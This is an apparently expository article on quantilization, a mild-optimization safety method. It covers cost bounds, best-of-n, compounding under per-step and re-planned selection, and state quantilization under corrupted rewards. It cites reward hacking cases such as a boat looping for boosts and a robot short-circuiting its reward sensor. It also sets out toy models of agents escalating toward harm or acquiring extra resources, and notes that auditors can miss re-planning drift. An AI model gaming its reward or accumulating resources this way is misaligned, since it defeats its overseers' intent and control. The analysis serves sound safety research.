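# Compounding optimization in sequential and repeated quantilization

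## What a quantilizer does and what its cost bound promises

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the better options of a trusted source instead of choosing the single best one. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit for AI safety theory, proposed the idea in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. Taylor wanted AI systems to do useful work with imperfectly specified goals, and wanted to quantify how much harm the imperfection could cause.

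Designers usually have to rank options by a proxy score, a measure of success that omits some of what they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. Profit is easy to specify, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's trades crash the market. People pursue proxies too, but they mostly try familiar things. A system that searches much more widely for the top score tends to find options that score well but aren't what the designer wants.

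Machine learning has produced many small cases of specification gaming, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several. A program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never completed the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to walk instead grew large legs and fell over, which gave them a high velocity.

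### The rule and its bound

Quantilization starts from a base policy $P$, a probability distribution over options, such as a model of what a human would do in the agent's place. Each option $a$ has a proxy score $U(a)$ and a hidden cost $C(a)$, the harm that the score leaves out. Nobody can write $C$ down (otherwise it would be in the score), but the designer trusts that $P$ keeps it low on average.

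Given a fraction $q$, a q-quantilizer sorts the options by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until they make up a share $q$ of the base policy's probability, and samples from those in the base policy's proportions. So $Q(a) = P(a)/q$ above the cut and $Q(a) = 0$ below it. If the cut falls inside an option, that option gets the leftover probability, which is less than $P(a)/q$. At $q = 1$ the agent imitates the base policy, and as $q$ shrinks toward 0 it approaches an agent that takes the highest-scoring option the base policy could produce. $Q$ is the base policy conditioned on a score in the top fraction $q$, which is why *Quantilizers and Generative Models* recommends sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer.

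The cost bound takes three lines:

1. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier: $Q(a) \le P(a)/q$.
2. Hidden cost is never negative, so $Q(a)\,C(a) \le P(a)\,C(a)/q$.
3. Summing over all options, $\mathbb{E}_Q[C] \le \mathbb{E}_P[C]/q$.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The derivation is appealing because it needs no information about what the hidden cost is or which actions incur it.

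Setting $C = 1$ for a disaster and 0 for everything else turns the cost bound into a bound on the probability of disaster. An old worry about agents that settle for "good enough" is that they could get there by building a ruthless maximizer and handing it the job. If human planners would do that one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most one time in ten thousand, however well the move scores. But this bound is 100 times the base policy's own probability of disaster, so it helps only if that probability is small. If the base policy causes a disaster one time in fifty, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability is never above 1.

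In the worst case, every harmful option is in the top fraction $q$, and quantilizing multiplies the base policy's expected harm by the full factor of $1/q$. If hidden cost is independent of the score, quantilizing leaves its expected value unchanged. The designer doesn't know which case applies, but the bound holds in both.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score among all rules that make no option more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base policy does. A rule that exceeds that limit for any option has a higher worst-case expected cost.

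Carey's proof shows why the second half holds. Suppose an adversary knows the agent's rule and can place the hidden cost anywhere, provided the base policy's average cost stays at $k$. The adversary puts all of it on the option whose probability has grown by the largest factor. If the agent is $t$ times as likely to pick that option as the base policy is, the agent's expected hidden cost is $tk$. The result is worse if the agent might pick an option that the base policy never picks, because the adversary can attach any cost to it without raising the base policy's average.

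The cost bound depends on quantilization's random draw. An agent that instead adds a bonus for human-likeness to the proxy score and takes the single option with the highest total has no guarantee when the options form a continuum, however large the bonus, because any single option then has probability zero under the base policy.

### When the bound applies

Line 2 of the derivation fails if hidden cost can be negative, which happens when the base policy does some good that the score doesn't measure. Suppose a human planner habitually double-checks figures, and the score doesn't reflect this. The planner's average hidden cost may then be low because a large benefit offsets a large harm, and selecting on the score can keep the harm while losing the benefit.

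Carey analyses how the bound changes when options can have hidden benefits, which count as negative costs. If no option has a hidden benefit larger than $b$, adding $b$ to every cost makes all of them non-negative, so the ordinary bound applies. Subtracting $b$ again gives an expected hidden cost of at most $k/q + (1/q - 1)b$, which is $10k + 9b$ for a 0.1-quantilizer. If hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee, because an adversary can put a huge cost on an option the agent favours and an offsetting benefit on one it neglects without changing the base policy's average. If harm has a limit but benefit has none, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximization, never from a quantilizer in between.

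We have to judge from the task how often hidden cost is one-sided. This seems plausible for a narrow job where the demonstrators' unscored habits matter little, but much less plausible for open-ended work with long chains of side effects.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), each with a deliberately misleading proxy score. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the proxy score got a high proxy score but a poor true score, and the quantilizers beat it on the true score. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizing gave a substantial gain only for the hopping robot at $q = 0.01$, and it did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. These included pinball, the only task where hidden cost could not be negative and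 the bound therefore applied.

That result doesn't contradict the theorem, which caps the harm but doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer outperforms its base policy. The cap applies to the exact distribution $Q$, but in practice a network trained on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations only approximates $Q$.

### Two ways to measure the selection

Most of the later calculations require a measure of how far an agent has moved from its base policy. The probability ratio of an option $a$ is $Q(a)/P(a)$, which is how many times as likely the option is under the agent as under the base policy. Maximum divergence is the natural logarithm of the largest probability ratio over all options. By the same argument as before, an agent with maximum divergence $D$ has an expected hidden cost at most $e^D$ times the base policy's.

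KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average where maximum divergence is a maximum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}\right].$$

Both are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For a q-quantilizer, the average logarithm and the largest both equal $\ln(1/q)$, because every option it can choose has the same ratio, $1/q$. The exception is an option that straddles the cut, which pulls the average down a little.

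For other agents, KL divergence and maximum divergence can differ enormously. Suppose an agent copies its base policy 99% of the time and otherwise takes an action that the base policy takes once in a billion decisions. Its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, the same as for a quantilizer that discards only the worst 14% of options, but its largest probability ratio is ten million. Only the maximum divergence gives the cost bound, because a small KL divergence still allows a catastrophic increase in the probability of one rare act.

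### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a practical method related to quantilization. It draws $n$ outputs from the base policy, usually a language model, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An output $a$ can only be selected if it is drawn at least once, which happens with probability at most $nP(a)$. Best-of-n therefore makes no output more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the base policy, so it has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

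The KL divergence is lower, because best-of-n spreads its choices more gently. With continuous scores, an option that beats a share $u$ of the base policy has ratio $nu^{n-1}$, which reaches $n$ only at the very top. Averaging the logarithm gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this formula is exact when each output has its own score and the scores are continuously distributed. Researchers had often used the formula as if it always held. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a base policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Sampling can at most double the better output's probability, so the true KL divergence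 stays below $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly right when the same output rarely appears twice among the $n$ draws, as with long passages of text.

| Agent | Largest probability ratio | Maximum divergence (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10, continuous scores | 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
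| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Best-of-100, continuous scores | 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 |

Best-of-10 has the same worst-case multiplier as a 0.1-quantilizer, although it looks milder in the last column. With continuous scores, it beats a random draw from the base policy about 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the quantilizer, as one would expect from Taylor's optimality theorem. Its advantage is convenience, since it needs only $n$ samples and no estimate of the score cutoff.

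In the worst case, raising $n$ increases hidden cost much faster than it increases the expected proxy score. Mroueh shows that when proxy scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain in expected score is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. For normally distributed scores, this caps the gain at about 1.7 standard deviations for $n = 10$ and 3.4 for $n = 1000$. The cap on hidden cost rises from 10 times the base policy's to 1000 times.

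Theoretical work has confirmed that the danger at large $n$ is real and not just the result of a loose bound. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the failure as a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with an imperfect score suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) upholds that finding.

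### A few bits of choice

A quantilizer is also roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is about 3.3 bits at $q = 0.1$ and 6.6 at $q = 0.01$.

To see why, fix a long list of random draws from the base policy. About one entry in every $1/q$ belongs to the top fraction $q$, so an optimizer that can only name a position in the list needs around $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to point at one. Conversely, take the best plan that fits in $m$ bits. If the base policy gives every $m$-bit plan a probability of around $2^{-m}$, then a quantilizer with $q$ near $2^{-m}$ must pick that plan or something that scores at least as well. The match is accurate to within a constant number of bits. The converse requires a base policy that weights plans by description length, which a model of human behaviour does loosely at best.

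The bits in this equivalence measure movement away from a particular base policy, and the results depend mostly on which base policy is chosen. If a coffee-making robot's base policy is random motor commands, two bits of selection leave it twitching on the floor. If the base policy is instead drawn from recordings of people steering the robot by joystick, who succeed in making coffee about half the time, the same two bits give a 0.25-quantilizer that should do better than they did. Sceptics therefore seem too quick to dismiss quantilizers on the grounds that an optimizer with a narrow output channel adds nothing to the older and not very promising idea of restricting what an AI can output.

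The cost bound is a solid guarantee for a single decision, provided the base policy is decent and the hidden costs are never negative. But agents doing real work rarely make only one decision, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI's announcement mentions. We therefore also need to know what happens to the $1/q$ factor when an agent makes several decisions.

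## Choosing what to select: single actions, whole plans or target states

An agent that makes several decisions can apply the top-fraction rule to different things, and what it applies the rule to largely determines what happens to the $1/q$ factor. Take an agent that trades stocks for a day, with a model of a human trader as its base policy, profit as its proxy score and $q = 0.1$. Its designer has four options:

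- Per-step quantilization selects every action separately. Before each trade, the agent ranks the trades that the human might make next and draws one from the top tenth.
- Whole-trajectory quantilization selects once. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, here a day. The agent considers complete days of trading as the human might carry them out, draws one from the most profitable tenth and follows it to the end.
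- Re-planning selects a plan again at every step. Before each trade, the agent draws a plan for the rest of the day from the top tenth, makes the first trade in it and discards the remainder.
- State quantilization selects a destination. The agent draws a situation to reach, such as a particular portfolio, from the high-scoring ones and then works towards it.

A trader can't strictly choose a trajectory, because the trajectory also depends on the market. The agent can only choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation that might arise. For tasks with many steps, Carey uses policies as the options and totals the proxy score and the hidden cost over a whole episode. The bound for a single decision then applies unchanged, so the expected hidden cost of the entire day is at most 10 times the human's, however many trades the day contains.

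Carey's imitation networks for the car, the hopping robot and pinball are examples of this. They act one move at a time, but Carey selected only once, by ranking whole recorded episodes by proxy score and discarding the lower-scoring ones. For each joint, the hopping robot made the average of the predicted movements, whereas a quantilizer would draw one at random. An average can be a movement that no demonstrator ever made, so the cost bound doesn't strictly cover this agent, even though it gained the most from quantilizing.

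### Three binary choices

A small example shows how the first three options differ. Suppose an agent makes three choices in a row, each 0 or 1. The base policy flips a fair coin for each choice, so each of the eight possible sequences has probability 1/8. The proxy score is the number of ones, and $q = 1/2$. We compare the probability that an agent using each option produces 111, the sequence with the highest score.

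Whole-trajectory quantilization keeps 111, 110, 101 and 011, which make up half of the base policy's probability. The agent draws evenly among them, so it produces 111 with probability 1/4, twice the base policy's rate.

It can also make this draw one choice at a time. Three of the four sequences begin with 1, so the first choice is 1 with probability 3/4. Two of those three continue with another 1, so the second choice is 1 with probability 2/3. Of the two sequences that begin with 11, one ends in 1 and the other in 0, so each final choice has probability 1/2. The product is $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, the same as before.

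The re-planning agent also starts with a 1 with probability 3/4, because its first plan comes from the same four sequences. After a first 1, it re-ranks the possible endings 11, 10, 01 and 00, each of which has probability 1/4 under the base policy. The best ending, 11, fills half of the top half, so the agent picks it with probability 1/2. The endings 10 and 01 tie for the remaining space, and breaking the tie at random gives each of them probability 1/4. The second choice is therefore 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$. When one choice remains, the top half contains only 1, so the agent always picks it. The agent therefore chooses 1 all three times with probability $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac34 \times 1 = \tfrac{9}{16}$, which is 4.5 times the base policy's rate.

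Under per-step quantilization, the agent chooses from the top half of {0, 1} at each step. That half is always 1, so the agent produces 111 every time, 8 times as often as the base policy does.

The table gives the probability that the next choice is 1 after every possible history.

| Choices so far | Base policy | Whole trajectory, selected once | Re-planned at every step | Per-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
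| none | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | never occurs |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | never occurs |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | never occurs |
| 00 | 1/2 | never occurs | 1 | never occurs |
| **Probability of 111** | 1/8 | 1/4 | 9/16 | 1 |
| **Probability ratio of 111** | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |

Suppose that 111 is a disaster that the score doesn't reflect. The cost bound for a 1/2-quantilizer caps the probability of 111 at 1/4. The whole-trajectory agent reaches this cap exactly, and the re-planning agent exceeds it, even though it drew every plan from a correct 1/2-quantilizer.

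The figure of 4.5 depends on how the agent breaks ties, because Carey's definition allows any order among options with equal scores. The ratio rises to 6 if the re-planning agent always prefers 10 to 01 and falls to 3 if it always prefers 01, so it is above 2 in either case.

Compared with a single whole-trajectory selection, re-planning adds only 0.25 to the average score but more than doubles the probability of the extreme sequence. The average number of ones is 1.5 for the base policy, 2.25 for a single whole-trajectory selection, 2.5 for re-planning and 3 for per-step selection.

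### Re-planning repeats the selection

As the gradual draw shows, the whole-trajectory agent can act one step at a time without losing safety, because its conditional probabilities account for the selection it has already made. After two ones, it is indifferent between ending in 1 and ending in 0, since 111 and 110 both passed the original cut. The re-planning agent ignores its earlier selection, applies a new cut to the one remaining choice and discards the 0.

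So we should count selections rather than actions. If the agent re-plans only once, after the first choice, and then sticks to the new plan, it produces 111 with probability $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac38$, a ratio of 3. If it follows the original plan for two choices and re-plans only the last, the probability is $\tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac12$, a ratio of 4. Each selection at $q = 1/2$ at most doubles the probability of any outcome, so the ratio can't exceed 4 with two selections or 8 with three.

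The sequence that a re-planning agent carries out needn't match any of the plans it drew. An auditor could easily miss this by examining every plan, confirming that each came from the top half, and concluding that the agent optimizes mildly. In the example, the agent produces 001 with probability 1/16, even though that sequence wasn't in the original top half, and it never produces 110, which was.

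Re-planning is useful because the world rarely goes as expected. An agent that selected a policy at the outset can still respond to events, because a policy contains a response to each situation. But someone has to compute and score all those responses in advance, whereas re-planning only deals with situations that come up.

Decision theorists know a version of this conflict from agents that rank policies by a quantile of the outcome, such as the median, instead of the average. These agents aren't quantilizers, but the policy that is best for the whole task may stop looking best halfway through. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) lists three responses from the literature:

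- A consequentialist agent follows whatever policy is optimal for the time that remains, even if the resulting behaviour isn't optimal for the task as a whole.
- A resolute agent adopts the best policy for the whole task at the start and never deviates from it.
- A sophisticated resolute agent also commits at the start, but to a policy that trades off how good it looks at the outset against how good it will look at each later step.

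Re-planning corresponds to the consequentialist response and whole-trajectory quantilization to the resolute one. A quantilizer has a reason beyond consistency to be resolute, because the cost bound for the whole episode holds only if it is.

A designer also has to decide where an episode ends. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on the forum LessWrong, qualifies the usual guarantee: if an agent quantilizes many episodes separately, such as each day of stock trading, correlations between the episodes can multiply into something worse. Suppose that harm arises only if the agent builds up the same risky position on five consecutive days. For this harm, selecting a whole trajectory within each day is then per-step selection, because the relevant trajectory spans all five days.

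### A hundred actions at the 99th percentile

People sometimes propose dropping the random draw and always taking an action at a fixed high percentile. The LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* asks why an agent shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always take the 99th-percentile action.

According to one answer on that page, quantilizing a single decision is reasonable if most of the danger lies in extreme options (at the 99.99th percentile, say) and a 99th-percentile action is good enough, as it would be for stacking blocks. The answer adds that chaining 100 actions at the 99th percentile isn't the same as picking a policy at the 99th percentile. The results soon fall outside the range of human behaviour, and the quantilizer's guarantee no longer applies.

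Suppose that each of 100 actions adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the score. The total then has a standard deviation 10 times that of a single action. A total at the 99th percentile is 2.33 of these larger standard deviations above the mean, or about 23 single-action standard deviations. This averages 0.23 per action, which is only about the 59th percentile for a single action. If every action is instead at the 99th percentile, the total is 23 of the larger standard deviations above the mean, which the base policy would reach less than once in $10^{100}$ episodes.

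According to the same answer, however, leaving the human distribution may be the purpose of an ambitious job, such as curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. Nobody can ask an agent for something unlikely and also restrict it to likely things. Moderation in each action might bring other benefits that we don't yet understand, though the answer presents this as speculation.

This is a fair reason to want a stronger agent, but it doesn't replace the lost guarantee. Moderation in each action means choosing something a person might plausibly do in the current situation. After many selected steps, the agent may be in a situation that no person has been in, and its moderation then depends on how well a model of human behaviour extrapolates to that situation.

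Selecting whole plans doesn't avoid the problem if success at the task is improbable. *The murderous shortcut* describes a deliberately unrealistic toy model in which an agent must place $N$ Lego bricks in a row while a human operator is present. At each step, the agent places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and does nothing with probability almost 1/2. With probability $10^{-20}$, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a brick. The model represents capability training by conditioning the whole plan on success, as a quantilizer would. Under this conditioning, the agent becomes more likely to press the button as the task gets longer.

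This is possible because conditioning on success is the same as quantilizing with $q$ equal to the base policy's chance of success, and the cost bound allows an expected cost up to $1/q$ times the base policy's. An agent that places each brick successfully about half the time completes an unbroken run of $N$ with probability roughly $2^{-N}$, so the multiplier is around $2^N$. By about 60 bricks, the multiplier has cancelled out the safety training, and the bound no longer rules anything out. A single selection is mild only if the designer fixes $q$ in advance and accepts that the agent will sometimes fail.

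### Selecting a state to reach

In state quantilization, the agent instead randomizes over where it ends up. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

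Their model has a finite set of states, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. In a corrupt state the two differ, and the agent can't tell which states are corrupt. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knows everything about the environment. An agent that always heads for the state with the highest observed reward can have almost the worst possible regret, because that state may be corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly, because it also settles on a single state.

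The state-quantilizing agent instead follows this procedure:

1. It wanders at random until it has visited every state.
2. It lists all states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$.
3. It picks one of them, with equal probability for each.
4. It goes there and stays.

Everitt and colleagues prove a bound on its regret. Let $S$ be the number of states and $m$ the largest number that may be corrupt. The proof assumes that high rewards are common, so that at least a share $1 - \delta$ of all states clear the threshold. At most $m$ of those states are corrupt, and in the worst case their true reward is zero. The agent therefore lands on an honest state with probability at least $1 - m/((1-\delta)S)$, and there it earns at least $\delta$ per step. A higher threshold raises the reward in honest states but shortens the list, so that corrupt states make up more of it. The best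 compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/S}$, which gives

$$\text{average regret per step} \le 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/S}\right)^2.$$

If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06.

The bound rests on four assumptions:

- The number of corrupt states is at most $m$.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
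- Every state has an action that lets the agent stay there.
- For every $\delta$, at most a share $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of all states must therefore offer a reward of at least 1/2.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to stay put is typically missing outside toy problems. The assumption about traps matters more for safety, because the agent explores every state before it selects anything, which is acceptable only if no state does irreversible damage. The bound also covers a long-run average, so it does not cover what the agent does on the way to its chosen state. Taylor's cost bound has neither limitation, because it covers everything the selected option leads to, including a single irreversible disaster.

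State quantilization avoids compounding because the agent selects only once. However, it draws evenly from a list of states, and an even draw isn't anchored to what a trusted person would do. In the three-choice example, the state to reach could be the total number of ones, which ranges from 0 to 3. With $q = 1/2$, a single even draw from the top two of these four totals picks 3 with probability 1/2, which is 4 times the base policy's rate. If the agent instead weights the totals by how often the base policy reaches them, the ratio is 2 again.

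Everitt and colleagues also tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The other tiles gave 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns which actions lead to the most reward. The last column below gives the expected true reward from a uniform random draw among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

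| Goal tiles | Q-learning, true reward | State quantilization, true reward at three thresholds | Expected from an even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to what the theory predicts. With one goal tile, they are lower than predicted and vary with the threshold, even though all three thresholds (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) admit the same two tiles, so the implemented agent was probably not drawing evenly from those two. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent commits permanently to one random tile.

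Randomizing over actions doesn't give the same protection as randomizing over states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with $n$ actions, where one leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1 and the rest all lead to the same corrupt state. When $n$ is large, common methods of randomizing over actions nearly always end up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A state quantilizer picks the honest state half the time, because only two states clear the threshold.

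Randomizing over high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, a wide range of policies will score well by visiting it, and a random draw only picks among routes to the same false reward. A commenter on *Explained Simply* raised a similar worry that an AI could fill the list of options with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. The reply was that the options come from a trusted distribution, so the AI can't pad the list. That reply doesn't apply to an agent that draws evenly from all policies.

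Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent for environments where staying put doesn't work. Each state's contribution to a policy's reward is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the state's observed reward. If a policy circles through four states and two of them have an observed reward of 1, each of those two contributes 1/4. The agent collects policies that earn their reward from non-overlapping groups of states, picks a state at random from all the groups combined, and follows the policy whose group contains that state. A policy that earns reward from many states is more likely to be chosen and also safer, because all of those states would have to be corrupt for its reward to be entirely false.

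The regret bound for this agent has the same form as before, but $\delta$ is now the total reward that a policy must earn from its group. If an agent has to spend 90% of its time travelling through states with no reward, $\delta$ is at most 0.1, and the bound allows a regret of at least 0.9 out of a possible 1. The agent would also have to evaluate every fixed policy in the environment before choosing one. Everitt and colleagues present the agent as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for practical use.

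## Calculating the cost bound over a long horizon

In the three-choice example, per-step quantilization at $q = 1/2$ made the sequence 111 eight times as likely as under the base policy, which is $(1/q)^3$, with one factor of $1/q$ for each selection. If each decision in a longer episode can only do its own separate damage, the expected harm over the whole episode is still at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. If the harm can depend on everything the agent has done so far, that factor can grow exponentially with the horizon $T$, the number of decisions in one episode.

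Let $k_t$ be the base policy's expected hidden cost at step $t$, and let $k$ be its expected total hidden cost over the episode. As a running example, take $q = 0.5$, $T = 10$ and $k_t = 0.001$ at every step, so $k = 0.01$. If one unit of cost is a million dollars of damage, the base policy does an average of 10,000 dollars of unscored damage per episode.

### Deriving the bounds

Whole-trajectory quantilization keeps the single-decision bound of $k/q$, which is 0.02 in the example. The total $k$ usually grows with the horizon $T$, because a longer episode gives the base policy more chances to do harm, but the factor $1/q$ does not depend on $T$.

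Under per-step quantilization, let $h_t$ stand for everything that has happened before the agent's action $a_t$. The agent draws each action from the top fraction of what the base policy would do after that history, so

$$Q(a_t \mid h_t) \le \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t)}{q}.$$

The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses to them. The world responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the responses cancel when we divide:

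$$\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q(a_t \mid h_t)}{P(a_t \mid h_t)} \le \frac{1}{q^T}.$$

If the hidden cost can be any function of the trajectory, we can repeat the single-decision argument with trajectories as the options. The expected hidden cost is then at most $k/q^T$. In the example this is 1,024 times 0.01, or 10.24.

Often the cost is a sum of amounts that the agent incurs along the way. The amount at step $t$ depends only on the first $t$ actions and the responses to them, and the agent has made only $t$ selections by then. Its expected value is therefore at most $k_t/q^t$, and the total is at most

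$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{k_t}{q^t}.$$

With a cost of 0.001 at each step, the powers of 2 from 2 to 1,024 add up to 2,046, which gives a bound of about 2.05. The bound depends on when the base policy incurs its cost. It would be 0.02 if the full 0.01 came at the first step and 10.24 if it came at the last. With equal costs, the last step contributes about half of the total, so ending the episode one step earlier roughly halves the bound.

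The bound is much smaller if the decisions are independent, meaning that earlier choices don't affect the situation at step $t$, what the base policy would do in it, or the cost of doing it. The agent then faces each situation as often as the base policy does, and only the selection at step $t$ can raise the cost of that step. Each term is at most $k_t/q$, so the total is at most $k/q$, the same as for a single selection.

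| How the agent selects | What the hidden cost can depend on | Bound on the expected hidden cost | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole trajectory | Anything in the episode | $k/q$ | 0.02 |
| Every step | Costs add up over independent decisions | $k/q$ | 0.02 |
| Every step | Costs add up, but each depends on the state reached | $\sum_t k_t/q^t$ | about 2.05 |
| Every step | Anything in the episode | $k/q^T$ | 10.24 |

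As bounds on the probability of a disaster, the last two would be uninformative, since they exceed 1.

Each exponent is the number of selections that can affect the cost. If the agent uses a different fraction at each step, we multiply the factors for the individual steps, and a step at which it imitates the base policy contributes a factor of 1. If the cost at step $t$ depends only on the agent's state before it acts, the exponent is $t - 1$ rather than $t$.

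All four bounds require that hidden costs are never negative. Carey's correction for hidden benefits also applies here, with the larger factor replacing $1/q$. Suppose an episode in the example can have a hidden benefit of up to 0.01, as large as its average cost. The bound for an arbitrary cost on the trajectory then doubles to about 20.5.

### A case that reaches the worst-case bound

A simple case reaches this bound exactly, even though multiplying worst cases together often gives a loose bound. Suppose that at every step the base policy takes a bold action with probability $q$ and a cautious one otherwise, and that the bold action always scores higher. The top fraction $q$ then contains only the bold action, so a per-step quantilizer always takes it. The quantilizer is therefore certain to take $T$ bold actions in a row, which the base policy does with probability $q^T$.

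Suppose that $T$ bold actions in a row lead to a harmful state and nothing else in the episode is harmful. In the running example, the base policy reaches that state once in 1,024 episodes. If the state costs 10.24, the base policy's expected cost is 0.01 and the agent's is 10.24, which equals the bound.

The same episode also attains the smaller bound of about 2.05. Suppose an unbroken run of bold actions incurs a cost of 0.002 after the first action, and that this cost doubles with each further action, reaching 1.024 after the tenth. The base policy's chance of an unbroken run halves at each step as the cost doubles, so its expected cost is 0.001 per step. The agent incurs all ten costs in full, for a total of 2.046.

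A stricter cut has this effect even in a short episode. At $q = 0.1$, the base policy takes nine bold actions in a row once in a billion episodes, while the agent does so in every episode. The resulting state is too rare to find by watching the base policy.

A chain of rare actions has this effect only if every action in it ranks in the top fraction by proxy score. If even one required action falls outside that fraction, the agent never takes it and so never reaches the harmful state. The danger comes from escalation, where each move toward harm also improves the score.

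Acquiring resources can easily have this form. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize control of resources if such policies are bizarre under its base distribution, which is right when the quantilizer selects once among complete policies. But suppose that a person asks for slightly more money or computer access than the job requires about one time in ten, and that extra resources always improve the score. A per-step quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ asks for more at every step. It can end up with resources that the base policy would almost never acquire, although a person might well have made each individual request.

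### How much selection each step may have

A designer can also start from the largest total factor that seems acceptable, $M$, and work backwards. For an arbitrary cost on the trajectory, the condition $1/q^T \le M$ gives

$$q \ge M^{-1/T}.$$

To keep the total factor at or below 100, the agent can use a $q$ as low as 0.63 at each step if there are 10 steps, 0.955 if there are 100 and 0.995 if there are 1,000. It can therefore discard up to the lowest-scoring 37%, 4.5% or 0.5% of the base policy's probability at each step. For a total factor of $M$ over $T$ steps, the share it can discard per step is close to $\ln M / T$ when $T$ is large, or about $4.6/T$ for a factor of 100.

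The designer might also know that costs are additive and that the base policy incurs them evenly over the episode. The designer can then select slightly more strictly, as the middle column shows.

| Horizon | Smallest $q$, any cost on the trajectory | Smallest $q$, evenly spread costs that depend on the state | Smallest $q$, independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.01 |
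| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.01 |

Knowing that costs add up is therefore of little use by itself. Independence makes almost all of the difference.

The designer needs an upper limit on $T$ to bound the cost. At $q = 0.955$, the factor in the bound reaches 100 at step 100 and 10,000 at step 200. If the agent decides for itself when to stop, no fixed $q$ below 1 keeps the factor within a given limit.

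For the same reason, we can infer very little from the claim that an agent discards only the worst 10% of its options until we know what counts as one option and how often the agent selects. If it writes a report by selecting once among complete drafts, the factor is 1.1. If it selects each of 25 sentences, the factor is about 14, and if it selects each of 500 words, the factor is more than $10^{22}$.

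### Repeated games

Taylor studied a sequence of independent games in which both the score and the hidden cost add up. To calculate what happens in this setting, we return to the example of 100 independent, normally distributed scores, each with a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and set $q = 0.01$.

An agent might apply the rule once, to complete sequences of 100 moves. The total again has a standard deviation of 10, and its top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The agent therefore gains about 27 points, or 0.27 per game. A move at the 99th percentile in any one game becomes about 1.8 times as likely as before.

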